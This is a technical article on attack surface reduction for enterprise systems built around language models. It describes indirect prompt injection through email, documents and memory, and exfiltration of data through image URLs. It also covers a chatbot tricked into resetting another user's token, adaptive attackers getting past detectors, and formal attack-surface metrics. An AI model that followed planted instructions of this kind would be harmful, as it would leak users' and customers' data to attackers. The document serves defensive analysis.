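# Attack Surface Reduction in LLM-Integrated Enterprise Systems: Definition, Methods and Measurement

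## How language models are built into enterprise systems and how they are attacked

Attack surface reduction makes a computer system safer by removing or restricting the parts an attacker could use to send data in, get data out or cause an action. Together, these parts form the system's attack surface. Security researchers developed and formally defined the idea for ordinary software such as operating systems and mail servers. Companies now need it for LLM-integrated systems, in which a large language model (LLM) reads company or outside data and its output goes to other programs or people.

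Each connection that makes such a system useful also gives an outsider another way to get instructions in or data out. For example, an assistant that reads incoming email takes in text written by strangers, and if it can also send email, it can leak the customer list. Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026), in *MATRA*, observe that security failures in this kind of software increasingly depend on how the model's output connects to tools, databases and other services, as well as on the model itself. In May, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced joint guidance with five partner agencies on AI systems that act on their own, and named privilege escalation (gaining rights that nobody meant to grant) among the new risks.

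### The parts, in the order data passes through them

A request starts with a user, such as an employee who asks why a customer's order is late. The program around the model combines the question with other text to build a context, which is all the text the model receives at one time. According to *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* (2026), the program typically combines the user's prompts, the conversation history, earlier tool calls and their results. The context also includes the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions.

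Because the model was not trained on the company's files, many systems add a search step called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on such systems, describes the usual design. A retriever turns the request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the stored passages whose numbers are closest, and adds their text to the model's context. Because the retriever selects passages by similarity alone, it can return a document that the user has no right to open unless the developers also make it check access rights.

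The model then continues the context one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its output may be an answer for the user or a call to a tool, which consists of the name of a function, such as a database query or an email sender, and the values to pass to it. Separate software, not the model, runs the function and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there. A model that chooses and calls tools over several steps is called an agent. The handover from generated text to running software matters a great deal for security because ordinary code can inspect or refuse a call at that point. Dehghantanha recommends that engineers treat the model as an untrusted generator of code and validate its output before anything runs.

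Many systems also keep a memory, which carries notes from one conversation into later ones, and an attack can persist there. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, several universities and security companies, describes a flaw in ChatGPT's Mac app. A malicious document or website could plant instructions in the app's memory that made it send all the user's later conversations to the attacker's server. The app put the user's text in the web address of an invisible image, and requesting the image from that address sent the text to the server.

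Finally, each tool runs under an account. A database or mail server grants access to that account and receives no information about whose words led the model to make the call. If the developers gave the tool a credential that covers every customer, every call the model makes through that tool can reach every customer's data, whoever is asking.

### Why the model has no reliable boundary between instructions and data

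The company trusts the system prompt, an employee's question and a stranger's email to different degrees. However, the software joins them into a single sequence of tokens, and the same layers of the network process the whole sequence (*Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, 2026).

David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field of a web form, and a vulnerable program inserts them into its own query. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the contents of the field to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the contents as a command. A language model has no such separation, since it predicts the next token from all the text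 so far. David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection.

Developers try to mark the boundary by wrapping retrieved text in tags, labeling each passage with its origin and adding warnings not to obey it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls these useful engineering practices that fall short of a hard security boundary. The tags, labels and warnings are more text in the same sequence, so they change how likely the model is to follow a planted sentence without making it impossible.

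*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that agents often need to pick up instructions during a task, for instance from a tool's description. An employee may also reasonably ask an assistant to follow the steps in the returns manual. Training a model to ignore every instruction outside the user's request would therefore not help. Even a model that recognised instructions perfectly would still need a way to decide which ones have authority.

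Prompt injection exploits all this, and it can be direct or indirect. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) defines direct injection as a user's attempt to override the instructions of the system or its developer. For example, a user might tell the assistant to ignore its rules and list the unpublished discount codes. In indirect injection, a third party plants the instructions in content that the model reads while doing someone else's task. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) credits Greshake and colleagues with an early demonstration of indirect injection in 2023, across several LLM-integrated applications.

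Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 gives an example. An attacker writes an email with hidden text asking for the last month of internal messages to be sent to a certain address, and can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. When a user asks the agent to summarise the inbox, the agent reads the hidden text and, if the attack works, forwards the messages as though the user had asked.

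Indirect attacks are usually the greater worry for a company. A direct attacker needs access to the assistant, so for an internal tool they must be an employee or have a stolen login. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that an indirect attacker only has to place text somewhere the agent will look, such as a web page, an email, a document or a database record. *AgentSys* (2026) adds that an innocent user triggers the attack, often when powerful tools are available.

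The planted text does not have to be worded as a command. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes attacks in which the model mistakes an attacker's data for another part of the context. For example, an email could contain a line formatted like a database result, showing that a manager has approved the sender's refund. A filter that searches for commands would miss this line because it does not contain any.

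### Attack success rate

Researchers usually report how well these attacks work as an attack success rate, the share of test attempts that reach the attacker's goal. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* stresses that an attempt does not succeed just because a planted instruction is in the context, since the model may not follow it.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) reports on an open competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models. About 3.2% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%.

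Such a rate depends on the test as well as the model, including the tasks, the attackers' skill and the number of attempts they get. It also depends on how compromised runs are identified. In the benchmark *INFUSE* (2026), a language model acting as judge counted 19.6% of attack runs as compromised on average, while a set of fixed checks counted 15.4%.

### Training, detection and attack surface reduction

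A company can make the model harder to fool, detect attacks, or leave a fooled model less to work with.

The companies that train models do most of the work of making them harder to fool, and they have made progress. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra against an automated attacker, and the share of indirect attacks that the model withstood in internal tests rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, maintains an outside benchmark of attacks from public competitions. An attacker with 15 attempts per scenario on this benchmark succeeded against Astra 8.5% of the time, down from 27.0% for its predecessor. Anthropic reports 1.0% for Claude Fable 5.1 on the same benchmark, and 0.0% in the scenarios where the model only calls tools.

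The benchmark replays a fixed set of attacks, so the low success rate above does not show that tool-calling assistants are safe. In the benchmark's coding scenarios, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.3% of the time within 15 attempts. Anthropic also tested coding with an adaptive attacker, a program that had practised on the 40 test scenarios against earlier Claude models. It succeeded in 9.26% of attempts, and with 200 attempts per scenario it succeeded at least once in 31 of the 40. Anthropic calls this setup deliberately permissive, since real attackers rarely know the system they are attacking and risk discovery each time they try. That is a fair caveat, but a support address accepts mail from anyone, and an attacker can practise on the same model if it is publicly sold.

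Detection adds a separate program that looks for attacks and raises an alarm or blocks them. With Anthropic's detectors switched on, the adaptive attacker's success fell to 2.05% of attempts and 18 of 40 scenarios. The success rate per attempt dropped by more than three quarters, but the number of scenarios in which the attacker succeeded dropped by less than half, and that number is the one that matters when an attacker can keep trying. David C warns in particular against filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can keep rewording an attack. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on a model to separate instructions from data. Nobody has proved this, but the adaptive results so far fit it.

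Attack surface reduction limits what a model's output can trigger, on the assumption that some attacks will fool the model. David C describes an LLM as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program with high privileges that an outsider manipulates into using them on the outsider's behalf. David C wants designers to concentrate on safeguards in ordinary code that constrain what the system can do, and passes on the rule that when a model processes a party's text, its privileges should drop to that party's level. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then have no more privileges than the stranger.

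A limit of this kind holds however clever the planted text is, provided the code that enforces it is sound. It also guards against the agent's own mistakes. Van hamme and colleagues consider an agent that, with no attacker involved, writes a faulty database command and corrupts customers' bookings. Giving the agent a read-only database account would prevent this. Such limits also remove useful functions, since an assistant with a read-only account cannot correct a misspelt address. Better training and detection are still worth having, because they reduce how often an attack reaches these limits.

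### The support assistant, an invented example

The benefits and drawbacks of each limit are easier to compare on one system. The example here is an invented support assistant that customer service employees use to investigate complaints and draft answers. It reads four untrusted sources, meaning sources whose text an attacker could have written.

| Untrusted source | Who can put text there |
|---|---|
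| Customer email | Anyone who knows the support address |
| Web pages | Site owners, and often anyone who leaves a comment |
| Document store | Customers, through the files they upload |
| Free-text database fields | Customers, for example in a delivery note |

The assistant can also take five consequential actions. An action is consequential if it changes stored data, runs code or sends data out.

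| Consequential action | What an attacker could do with it |
|---|---|
| Write to the customer database | Change a delivery address or a refund |
| Email any address | Send customer data to an outside mailbox |
| Fetch any URL (web address) | Send data out as part of the address |
| Run shell commands | Run code on the machine that hosts the assistant |
| Show replies whose images load from outside | Send data out in an image's address when the employee's screen loads it |

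All four sources feed into one model context, which can trigger all five actions without prior human approval. The assistant can also read every customer's records. This access determines how much an attacker can steal through the five actions, although reading is not a consequential action by itself.

Van hamme and colleagues analyse a similar case, in which a small software business uses the open-source agent OpenClaw to help with customer support. A malicious customer sends an email with instructions hidden in an attachment. When the agent processes the email, the instructions direct it to look up other customers' records and send them out, by email or inside an image address, within a single turn. The attacker needs no technical skill beyond writing a convincing message. The researchers rate the injection step as highly likely to succeed even after the business adds controls on outgoing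 data, because reading customers' email is part of the agent's job.

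## What "attack surface" means in ordinary software

In early 2003, a security team at Microsoft wanted to know how much more secure the next version of Windows was than the version on sale. Nobody could tell them, including the academics they asked. Howard (2003), in *Fending Off Future Attacks by Reducing Attack Surface*, proposed the easier task of counting the features an attacker could target in each version. The count does not show whether any of those features has a flaw. It is still useful because an attacker cannot exploit a flaw in a feature that is not running, even if nobody has discovered the flaw yet.

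### Howard's count of Windows features

Howard's team reviewed old Windows vulnerabilities and listed 17 attack vectors, the kinds of feature that attackers tend to target. The list includes open sockets (points where a program accepts network connections), services that start by default, services that run with full system privileges, enabled guest accounts and files with weak access controls. Each vector has a weight, from 0.1 for a low threat to 1.0 for a severe one. A running machine's Relative Attack Surface Quotient is the sum of the weights of everything found on it. Howard published scores for seven configurations.

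| Windows configuration | Score |
|---|---|
| NT 4 | 316.9 |
| NT 4 with the Option Pack, which adds the web server IIS | 597.9 |
| Windows 2000 | 348.9 |
| XP | 189.5 |
| XP with its firewall on | 124.4 |
| Server 2003 | 173.9 |
| Server 2003 with IIS 6.0 | 188.8 |

Server 2003 scored half as much as Windows 2000. Adding the IIS web server nearly doubled the score of NT 4 but added only 9% to that of Server 2003, for which Microsoft had redesigned IIS. Switching on XP's firewall cut the score by a third, although the programs behind it stayed the same.

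Howard, Pincus and Wing, in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, added three vectors for scripts that the browser and mail program could run, bringing the total to 20, and set out the weights. An open socket counts 1.0. An installed service counts 0.4, plus 0.8 if it runs by default and 0.9 if it runs as an administrator, so a service with both properties counts 2.1. As a check, they scored two systems before and after applying Microsoft's own security checklists. NT 4 with IIS fell from 598.3 to 395.4, and Windows 2000 from 342.2 to 305.1. These drops are unsurprising because the checklists disable services and accounts that the score counts. The Code Red worm of 2001 provides better evidence because it did not affect machines locked down in this way.

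In the same paper, Howard and colleagues warn against reading much into the total. With equal weights, a system with ten weak accounts and no open sockets gets the same score as one with ten open sockets and no weak accounts, although the two are open to quite different attacks. The researchers therefore prefer to compare systems one vector at a time. The sum also treats each feature as independent of the others, so a socket counts the same whether an administrator's service or an ordinary user's service opened it. Howard adds that developers could lower the score artificially by routing several functions through a single counted feature.

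Manadhata and Wing (2011), in *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface*, describe trying Howard's method on four versions of Linux. They found 14 attack vectors by reading public vulnerability bulletins, but they had no systematic way to choose the weights, so they weighted all 14 equally. The method depended on an expert who knew the product and the history of attacks on it, and they wanted a definition that someone without that knowledge could apply to any program.

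### The formal definition

Manadhata and Wing observe that an attacker has to send data into a system or receive data from it, so they count whatever makes either possible as part of the attack surface. They define "into" and "from" relative to the system's environment, which has three parts: a user, who represents the attacker; a data store, which holds things like files, cookies and database records; and the other systems that this one communicates with. For a web server, the other systems might be an application server and a staff directory.

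The attack surface then consists of three sets.

The first set, M, contains the program's entry points and exit points, which are methods, or functions in its code. A method is a direct entry point if the user or another system calls it and passes it data, if it reads from the data store, or if it calls another system and gets data back. It is an indirect entry point if it receives such data from another entry point in the same program. For example, when someone logs in to a web server, the method that accepts the password is a direct entry point. If it passes the password to a method in the authentication module, that method is an indirect entry point. Exit points are defined in the same way, but for data leaving the program. A method that writes to a log file is a direct exit point, and a method that prepares the text for it is an indirect one.

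The second set, C, contains the channels through which an attacker connects, such as network sockets. The third, I, contains the untrusted data items, which are persistent items, such as files or database records, that a direct entry point reads or a direct exit point writes. They matter because an attacker can attack the program without connecting to it, by changing a file that the program will read later.

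A system's attack surface is the triple (M, C, I), defined relative to the stated environment. If a company disconnects its web server from the staff directory, a method whose only outside connection was to the directory stops being a direct entry point, even though the code hasn't changed.

### When one attack surface is larger than another

System A has a larger attack surface than system B if each of A's three sets contains everything in B's corresponding set and at least one contains something more. In symbols, M_A ⊇ M_B, C_A ⊇ C_B and I_A ⊇ I_B, with at least one inclusion strict. Some systems cannot be ranked this way. If A has an upload function that B lacks, and B has a printing function that A lacks, neither surface is larger.

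Where the test does apply, Manadhata and Wing prove that every potential attack on B is also a potential attack on A, and that A has others as well. They model the system and everything in its environment as automata, which are abstract machines that change state by performing actions. A potential attack is any sequence of actions in which the system receives data from its environment or sends data to it. The two systems must face the same attacker and environment and differ only in their attack surfaces.

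To prove this, suppose A has everything B has, plus one extra method. A can perform any sequence of actions that B can, so every potential attack on B is also a potential attack on A. If the extra method is a direct entry or exit point, then by definition something in the environment can exchange data with it, so at least one sequence includes it. B cannot produce that sequence because it lacks the method. If the extra method is an indirect entry point, it can run after a direct entry point, which also gives a sequence that B cannot produce. The same is true of an indirect exit point, which can run before a direct exit point.

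Suppose the extra item is a channel. In the model, every channel is a precondition for at least one method, so B, which lacks the channel, can never run that method, and the first argument applies again. The argument for an extra data item is similar.

For developers, this means that a new version which only adds features always has a larger attack surface than the old one. The theorem is limited, however, because "potential attack" is such a broad term that it includes an ordinary customer logging in, since that also sends data to the system. The theorem guarantees more potential attacks but doesn't establish how many of them could do any harm.

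### Turning the sets into numbers

Set inclusion cannot show how much larger a surface is, and it gives a method that controls the whole machine the same importance as a harmless one. Manadhata and Wing therefore give each item a ratio:

der = damage potential ÷ effort

For a method, the damage potential depends on its privilege, because an attacker who takes over a method can do whatever that method may do. For a channel it depends on the protocol, and for a data item on its type, since a file can carry executable code and an entry in the Windows registry cannot. Effort stands for the access rights that the attacker must first obtain. The measurement is again a triple, with one sum for each set:

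(Σ der(m), Σ der(c), Σ der(d))

Here m runs over the entry and exit points, c over the channels and d over the untrusted data items.

A small invented file server illustrates the arithmetic. The values come from *Measuring the Attack Surfaces of Two FTP Daemons*, in which Manadhata, Wing and colleagues compare two programs that serve files over a network. A method that runs as root, the account with full control of the machine, has a damage potential of 5, and one that runs with a logged-in user's privileges has 3. Sockets and files have a damage potential of 1. The effort is 5 for anything that requires root access, 3 for anything that requires a login and 1 for anything open to everyone.

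| Part of the file server | Number | Ratio | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods that run as root, open before login | 2 | 5/1 | 10 |
| Methods that run as root, open after login | 3 | 5/3 | 5 |
| Methods with the user's privileges, open after login | 4 | 3/3 | 4 |
| Network socket open to everyone | 1 | 1/1 | 1 |
| Files open to everyone | 2 | 1/1 | 2 |
| Files open only to root | 5 | 1/5 | 1 |

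The measurement is (19, 1, 3). If the developers make the server give up root privileges once a user has logged in, the three methods in the second row contribute 1 each, and the total for methods falls from 19 to 17. If they instead keep the privileges and require a login for one of the two methods in the first row, its contribution drops from 5 to 1.67, and the total falls to 15.67. Neither change removes a method, so the sets stay the same and only the measurement shrinks. A second theorem covers such cases. All else being equal, raising an item's damage potential or lowering the effort needed to use it never removes a potential attack and may add some.

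### Measurements of real software

The researchers compared two file servers, ProFTPD 1.2.10 and Wu-FTPD 2.6.2, each with under 30,000 lines of code. They found direct entry and exit points by searching the code for calls to standard input and output functions, and found the channels and files by watching the programs run. They had no tool to trace indirect entry and exit points, so the method counts for both servers are too low.

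| | ProFTPD | Wu-FTPD |
|---|---|---|
| Direct entry and exit points | 107 | 119 |
| Score for methods | 322.0 | 392.3 |
| Score for channels | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Score for data | 18.9 | 17.6 |

The ProFTPD scores in this table are calculated from the paper's counts and weights because its printed totals contain errors (methods appear as both 321.9 and 312.99, and data as 21.5). The two servers rank in the same order with either set of figures.

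Wu-FTPD scores higher for methods mainly because 39 of its entry and exit points run as root and are open before login, compared with 27 in ProFTPD. ProFTPD scores higher for data because more of its files are open to everyone, and the metric gives those files more weight. An unweighted count would put Wu-FTPD higher, with 44 data items to ProFTPD's 42, counting each file once for reading and once for writing. Manadhata and colleagues leave the choice to the administrator. ProFTPD is the better choice for someone worried about an intruder gaining control of the machine, and Wu-FTPD for someone worried about the stored files.

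They also compared the method scores with published vulnerability reports. Wu-FTPD had more reports in all three databases they checked: one against none, four against two, and seven against three. This fits the scores, but two programs are too few to establish a correlation, and a server that researchers study more would also collect more reports.

Manadhata and Wing also measured two mail servers, Courier-IMAP and Cyrus. They say the mail and file server results agreed with their intuition, which is weak support for a metric meant to replace expert intuition.

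Manadhata, Karabulut and Wing (2008), in *Measuring the Attack Surfaces of SAP Business Applications*, examined three versions of a core component of NetWeaver, the platform on which SAP's business applications run. They needed different weights for this software because all of NetWeaver's code runs with the same privilege, so privilege could not separate dangerous methods from harmless ones. They used the source of a method's input instead. SAP had already listed possible attacks on the component and rated their severity, and from the average ratings they derived values of 35 for an input parameter, 18 for stored data and 1 for data from another system. For attacker effort, they assigned 1 to a public interface and 18 to an internal one. A method with two input parameters and three calls to another system has a damage potential of 2 × 35 + 3 × 1 = 73. Divided by effort, this adds 73 to the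 total if the method is public and about 4 if it is internal.

| Version | Public entry and exit points | Internal entry and exit points | Score for methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 63 | 0 | 4,649.00 |
| Second | 67 | 0 | 4,687.00 |
| Third | 71 | 4 | 5,298.44 |

In the third version, SAP made one of the public interfaces internal to reduce risk. That change alone would have lowered the score, but new features in the same release outweighed it, and the score rose by 13%. Manadhata and colleagues built their tool into the programming environment SAP's developers already used, so that developers could see the effect of a new function before adding it.

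### Evidence that the measurement tracks security

Manadhata and Wing ran three studies to validate the metric, which they call exploratory studies. Two of them, a statistical analysis of Microsoft's security bulletins and a survey of expert Linux users, examine how the metric works. They chose unrelated methods and different operating systems so that agreement between the two studies would be hard to attribute to the quirks of either one.

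The third study tests whether the score reflects risk. A patch that repairs a vulnerability makes a program safer, so it should lower the score. Most patches did so in open-source programs including Firefox and ProFTPD. This result does not show that attackers succeed less often against the program with the lower score, which a buyer choosing between two products would want to know.

Individual incidents provide more direct evidence. Firefox 1.5 and Firefox 2.0 contained the same flaw in the code for SSL 2, an old encryption protocol. According to the SAP study, attacks that exploit the flaw do not work on version 2.0 because Mozilla had reduced that version's attack surface. Some versions of Windows were protected from the Sasser, Zotob and Nachi worms for the same reason. These cases show that reducing the attack surface can protect a program that still contains a flaw, but they are not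 a random sample, so they cannot show how often it does.

### Limits of the metric

A standard risk calculation would multiply each item's ratio by the probability that the item has an exploitable flaw. Nobody can estimate that probability reliably, so Manadhata and Wing set it to 1 for everything, in effect assuming that every method is exploitable. This is sensible for planning against unknown flaws, but it means that thorough testing does not lower the score. The score does not indicate how many vulnerabilities a system has. The model also leaves out the attacker's skill and resources.

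The weights are subjective, and Manadhata and Wing say that software cannot assign them. In the file server example, requiring a login for one method lowered the total by 3.33, and giving up root privileges after login lowered it by 2. If the effort of obtaining a login is set to 2 instead of 3, the first change lowers the total by 2.5 and the second by 3, which reverses their ranking. Both values fit the agreed order, in which a login is harder to get than no access and easier to get than root. A team that uses such scores to choose between changes should therefore try several sets of weights.

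Adding up ratios can also hide a single severe danger. Manadhata and Wing give the example of one system with 1,000 entry points that each score 1, and another with a single entry point that scores 999. The first has the larger measurement, although it is intuitively safer. They address this by comparing only similar systems, such as two versions of one product or two file servers, whose items have comparable ratios, and they do not expect such extremes there. That expectation is reasonable for file servers, but less so for software that combines many harmless lookups with one very powerful function, as the support assistant does with its shell commands.

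Measuring entry points in this way also requires the source code, which companies that buy their software often do not have. In *Quantifying the Attack Surface of a Web Application*, Heumann, Keller and Türpe designed a website metric that a tester can apply mostly from a browser. It has 22 components, including forms, file uploads, cookies and scripts loaded from other sites. To keep the metric practical, they left out how a site uses the databases behind it. They expect a smaller attack surface to mean fewer vulnerabilities if all else is equal, but note that it rarely is, because code quality and users' behaviour also differ.

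### Six families of definition

Many researchers were still using the phrase "attack surface" without the formal definition after it was well established. In *Attack Surface Definitions*, Theisen, Munaiah and colleagues (2018) reviewed 644 works found in searches up to mid-2016. Of these, 459 (71%, or 77% after excluding 51 irrelevant works) used the phrase without defining it or citing a definition. Another 86 cited a definition, and 48 gave their own.

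Other works had cited 19 of the 48 definitions, and the reviewers sorted those 19 into six families.

| Family | What the attack surface consists of |
|---|---|
| Methods | The program's methods, channels and data |
| Adversaries | All the ways an attacker could cause damage |
| Flows | The paths that data and control take through the system |
| Features | A list of features open to attack, such as ports and running services |
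| Barriers | The defences, such as firewalls and security policies |
| Reachable vulnerabilities | The flaws that users can reach |

Theisen and colleagues place the definition by Howard, Pincus and Wing in the methods family and treat it as the standard one. They still advise people to choose the family that suits their field and to say which one they mean.

The choice of definition can determine whether a change counts as a reduction. Patching the only known flaw in a network service removes one reachable vulnerability but leaves the number of features unchanged, while switching the service off lowers both counts. A program with no flaws has no attack surface under the last definition in the table, but it could have a very large one under Manadhata and Wing's.

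## What counts as attack surface when a language model reads the data

Manadhata and Wing define attack surface using three sets: entry and exit points, channels, and untrusted data items. A developer can list the members of each set for the support assistant.

| Set | In an LLM-integrated system | In the support assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Entry points | Functions that bring text into the context | Chat box, mail reader, web page fetcher, document retriever, database lookup |
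| Exit points | Functions that act on the model's output or send it out | Mail sender, web page fetcher, database update, shell, reply display |
| Channels | Connections between the system and its surroundings | The employee's browser session and the links to the mail server, database and web |
| Untrusted data items | Stored text that an outsider can write or read | Emails, uploaded files, delivery notes |

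The web page fetcher appears twice because it sends an address out and brings a page back. An employee's question is missing from the last row because that row includes only items that persist between runs. Manadhata and Wing treat anything an attacker sends directly as part of the entry point that receives it. An uploaded file persists, so a customer can plant text in it today that the assistant retrieves next month.

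### How the model connects every source to every action

The function that calls the model receives text from the entry points in the table, which makes it an indirect entry point. The tools receive their values from the model, so they are indirect entry points too. Ordinary programs also have such chains, but only where a programmer wrote a call from one method to the next. In a conventional help desk program, the code that displays an email usually has no connection to any code that runs shell commands. In the support assistant, the two connect like this:

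1. A stranger's email arrives, and the mail reader adds its text to the context.
2. The model generates its output from the whole context, so any part of the email can affect any part of the output.
3. The output can be a call to any tool available in that context, including the shell.
4. Ordinary code runs the tool with the values the model supplied.

The formal definition must be loosened somewhat to cover the second step, because it requires the same data item to appear in both methods, and a model often writes something new. For example, an email could persuade the assistant to empty a log folder without containing the shell command that does it. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) uses a test that suits agents better. It defines a source as a tool call whose output may bring attacker-controlled data into the context, and a sink as a tool call whose input can cause side effects. The two are connected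 if the attacker's content reaches the sink or influences the call, even if none of the original wording remains.

A source-action pair is one untrusted source and one consequential action connected by the same context. A context with n sources and m actions has n × m pairs, so the support assistant has 4 × 5 = 20. Each new source adds a pair for every action, and vice versa.

| Version of the assistant | Sources × actions | Pairs |
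|---|---|---|
| As defined | 4 × 5 | 20 |
| With a calendar that accepts outside invitations | 5 × 5 | 25 |
| With a tool that issues gift cards | 4 × 6 | 24 |
| With both additions | 5 × 6 | 30 |
| Without web access | 3 × 4 | 12 |

The calendar alone adds five pairs and the gift card tool alone adds four, but together they add ten because the calendar can also trigger the gift card tool. Removing web access has a large effect because it eliminates both a source (web pages) and an action (fetching any URL).

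The count depends on how developers divide the work between contexts. Suppose they split the original assistant into two contexts with two sources each, and gave one context two of the actions and the other three. The total would be 2 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 10 source-action pairs, as long as no text passed between the contexts.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) applies the same reasoning to ChatGPT. An attacker needs both a way to influence the system and a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, so a defender can limit either one.

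*LLMs in Applications*, by the security testing company Include Security, describes a support chatbot whose single action is resetting customers' access tokens. Its system prompt restricts each customer to resetting their own. The chatbot refuses when a customer named Eve asks it to reset Bob's token, but complies when she claims that Bob asked for the reset. Include Security advises testers to assume that a user can access any data the model can read and trigger any action it can take.

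### The surfaces in Dehghantanha and Homayoun's survey

Dehghantanha and Homayoun organise the attack surface by the stage at which an attack enters the system. For each stage they list what the attacker typically needs and where the effects can persist.

| Surface | What the attacker needs | Where the effects persist |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outside content | A way to put text in front of the model | The current session |
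| Document indexing | The ability to change the stored documents | The search index |
| Document retrieval | Unvetted sources or weak access control | Not applicable |
| Tools | A tool with poorly checked inputs | The agent's workspace |
| Outside services | An access token with overly broad rights | The token |
| Memory | A memory that the system can write to | The memory |
| Other agents | An open message channel with weak authentication | The network of agents |
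| Supply chain | The company's trust in an outside plugin or package | The update channel |

Unlike the pair count, the last column shows how many requests an attack can affect. A planted instruction in an email may affect only one session, while a poisoned document can affect every later request that retrieves it.

The survey also describes attacks that take more than one action. An agent might run code that writes a file, and later read that file as part of another task. Each step can look harmless by itself. In the support assistant, a file the shell writes would then be another untrusted source.

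Researchers have studied some of these surfaces much more than others. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) examined 74 papers that describe attacks through a specific channel, of which 17 involve retrieved documents and only 5 involve messages between agents. The multi-agent row therefore rests on less evidence, but that doesn't mean the risk is small.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun also define a trusted computing base, meaning the components whose compromise would undermine the security of the whole system. They include:

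- the model's weights and the system prompt
- the software that runs and restricts tools
- the systems that store secrets and issue credentials
- the indexing pipeline and stores for the company's own documents

User input, outside content and tool results are not part of it.

This boundary is hard to draw in the support assistant, whose document store holds customers' uploads next to the company's manuals. The company would have to separate the two before it could trust the store. Counting the model's weights as trusted is also odd, since the survey treats the model as an untrusted generator of code. The two positions are compatible if trusting the weights means only that nobody has tampered with them, because an untampered model can still follow a planted instruction.

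### Two worst-case assumptions

Dehghantanha and Homayoun tell operators to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), written for the security company NCC Group, goes further and recommends treating the model as a potential attacker. Designers would then give the model only the access they would give an attacker.

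These assumptions resemble Manadhata and Wing's assumption that every method has an exploitable flaw. Training the model to resist attacks does not shrink the attack surface under this definition, just as more thorough testing does not lower their score.

Fooling a model, however, differs from exploiting a flawed method. Exploiting a method gives an attacker that method's privileges, and a patch can remove the flaw. An attacker who fools the model can try every tool in its context, and no known patch prevents this completely, but the same planted text may work on one attempt and fail on the next.

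A low attack success rate in a test is a weak reason to abandon the worst-case assumption. In *Where You Inject Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write attacks against GPT-4o, then used it, without retraining, against GPT-5.4, a newer OpenAI model that has since been superseded. The trained model's attacks succeeded in a third of 30 test cases. Three standard attack texts planted in the same places failed in every case, so a company that tested only those texts would have measured a success rate of zero.

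The same researchers found that failed attacks often drew no explicit refusal. GPT-5.4 ignored 67% of the attacks it read but did not carry out, and explicitly rejected the other 33%.

In *Trust-Authorization Mismatch in LLM Agent Interactions*, Shi, Du and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for assuming the worst. Suppose a program could decide whether any given agent would ever take a forbidden action. Someone could then build an agent that simulates an arbitrary computation and deletes the system's root directory only if the computation finishes. To decide whether this agent is safe, the program would have to solve the halting problem, which is impossible in general.

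This proof rules out a checker that works for every possible agent, but developers may still be able to verify a particular one. The proof also assumes that the agent can delete the directory. If it can't, the question is easy to answer, which is a good argument for removing dangerous tools.

### What belongs in the attack surface

*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) has a narrow definition. At each step of a task, the attack surface is the number of tools visible to the model that carry a medium or high risk:

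AS(V) = |{tool i in V : risk(i) is medium or high}|

Here V is the set of tools visible at that step. The support assistant would score 4 if all its risky tools were visible. Its fifth action does not count because the employee's screen loads outside images without a tool call. Hiding the mail sender until a task needs it would lower the score to 3 in the meantime, but the score would stay at 4 if the assistant stopped reading customers' email.

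*Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) takes one of the broader views, describing the model as an agent's primary attack surface and saying that extending an agent's capabilities directly increases the attack surface. Disagreement over how broadly to define the term matters most for the model's susceptibility, its memory, third-party tool descriptions and harm that involves no attacker.

The argument for leaving the model's susceptibility to attacks out of the attack surface is that developers can count sources and actions from the system's design, without running the model. The count is the same each time and does not depend on the attacker's skill. Manadhata and Wing separated attack surface from code quality, and a model's resistance to attacks plays a similar role to code quality. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey that covers robots, also separates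 where an attack enters from how it works, since one technique can enter in many places.

The argument for including how easily each source can be used to fool a model is that sources differ greatly in this respect, and a simple pair count treats them as equal. Guo and colleagues planted the same instruction in different places and measured how often agents followed it after reading it. GPT-4o agents followed it 55% to 64% of the time when it was in web pages and reviews, depending on the group of tasks, but only 19% to 36% of the time when it was in emails.

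Weights based on such results would soon be out of date, though. Attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro worked better through shared documents and calendar entries than through the places that worked best on GPT-4o. The software around the model matters too. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026) switched two web agents from GPT-5 to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the attack success rate rose by 27 percentage points for one agent and by less than 1 point for the other. A company would have to remeasure its weights whenever it changed the model or the software around it, so it makes more sense to report susceptibility separately.

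An assistant's memory belongs in the count, although a strict reading of Manadhata and Wing's definition excludes it. Their definition requires untrusted data items to be visible to both the system and the attacker, and the assistant's notes are private. But an attacker can still write to those notes through the model, as in the flaw in ChatGPT's Mac app. Memory adds a source, because later conversations read it, and a consequential action, because writing to it changes stored data. Giving the support assistant a memory would raise its count from 20 to 5 × 6 = 30 pairs.

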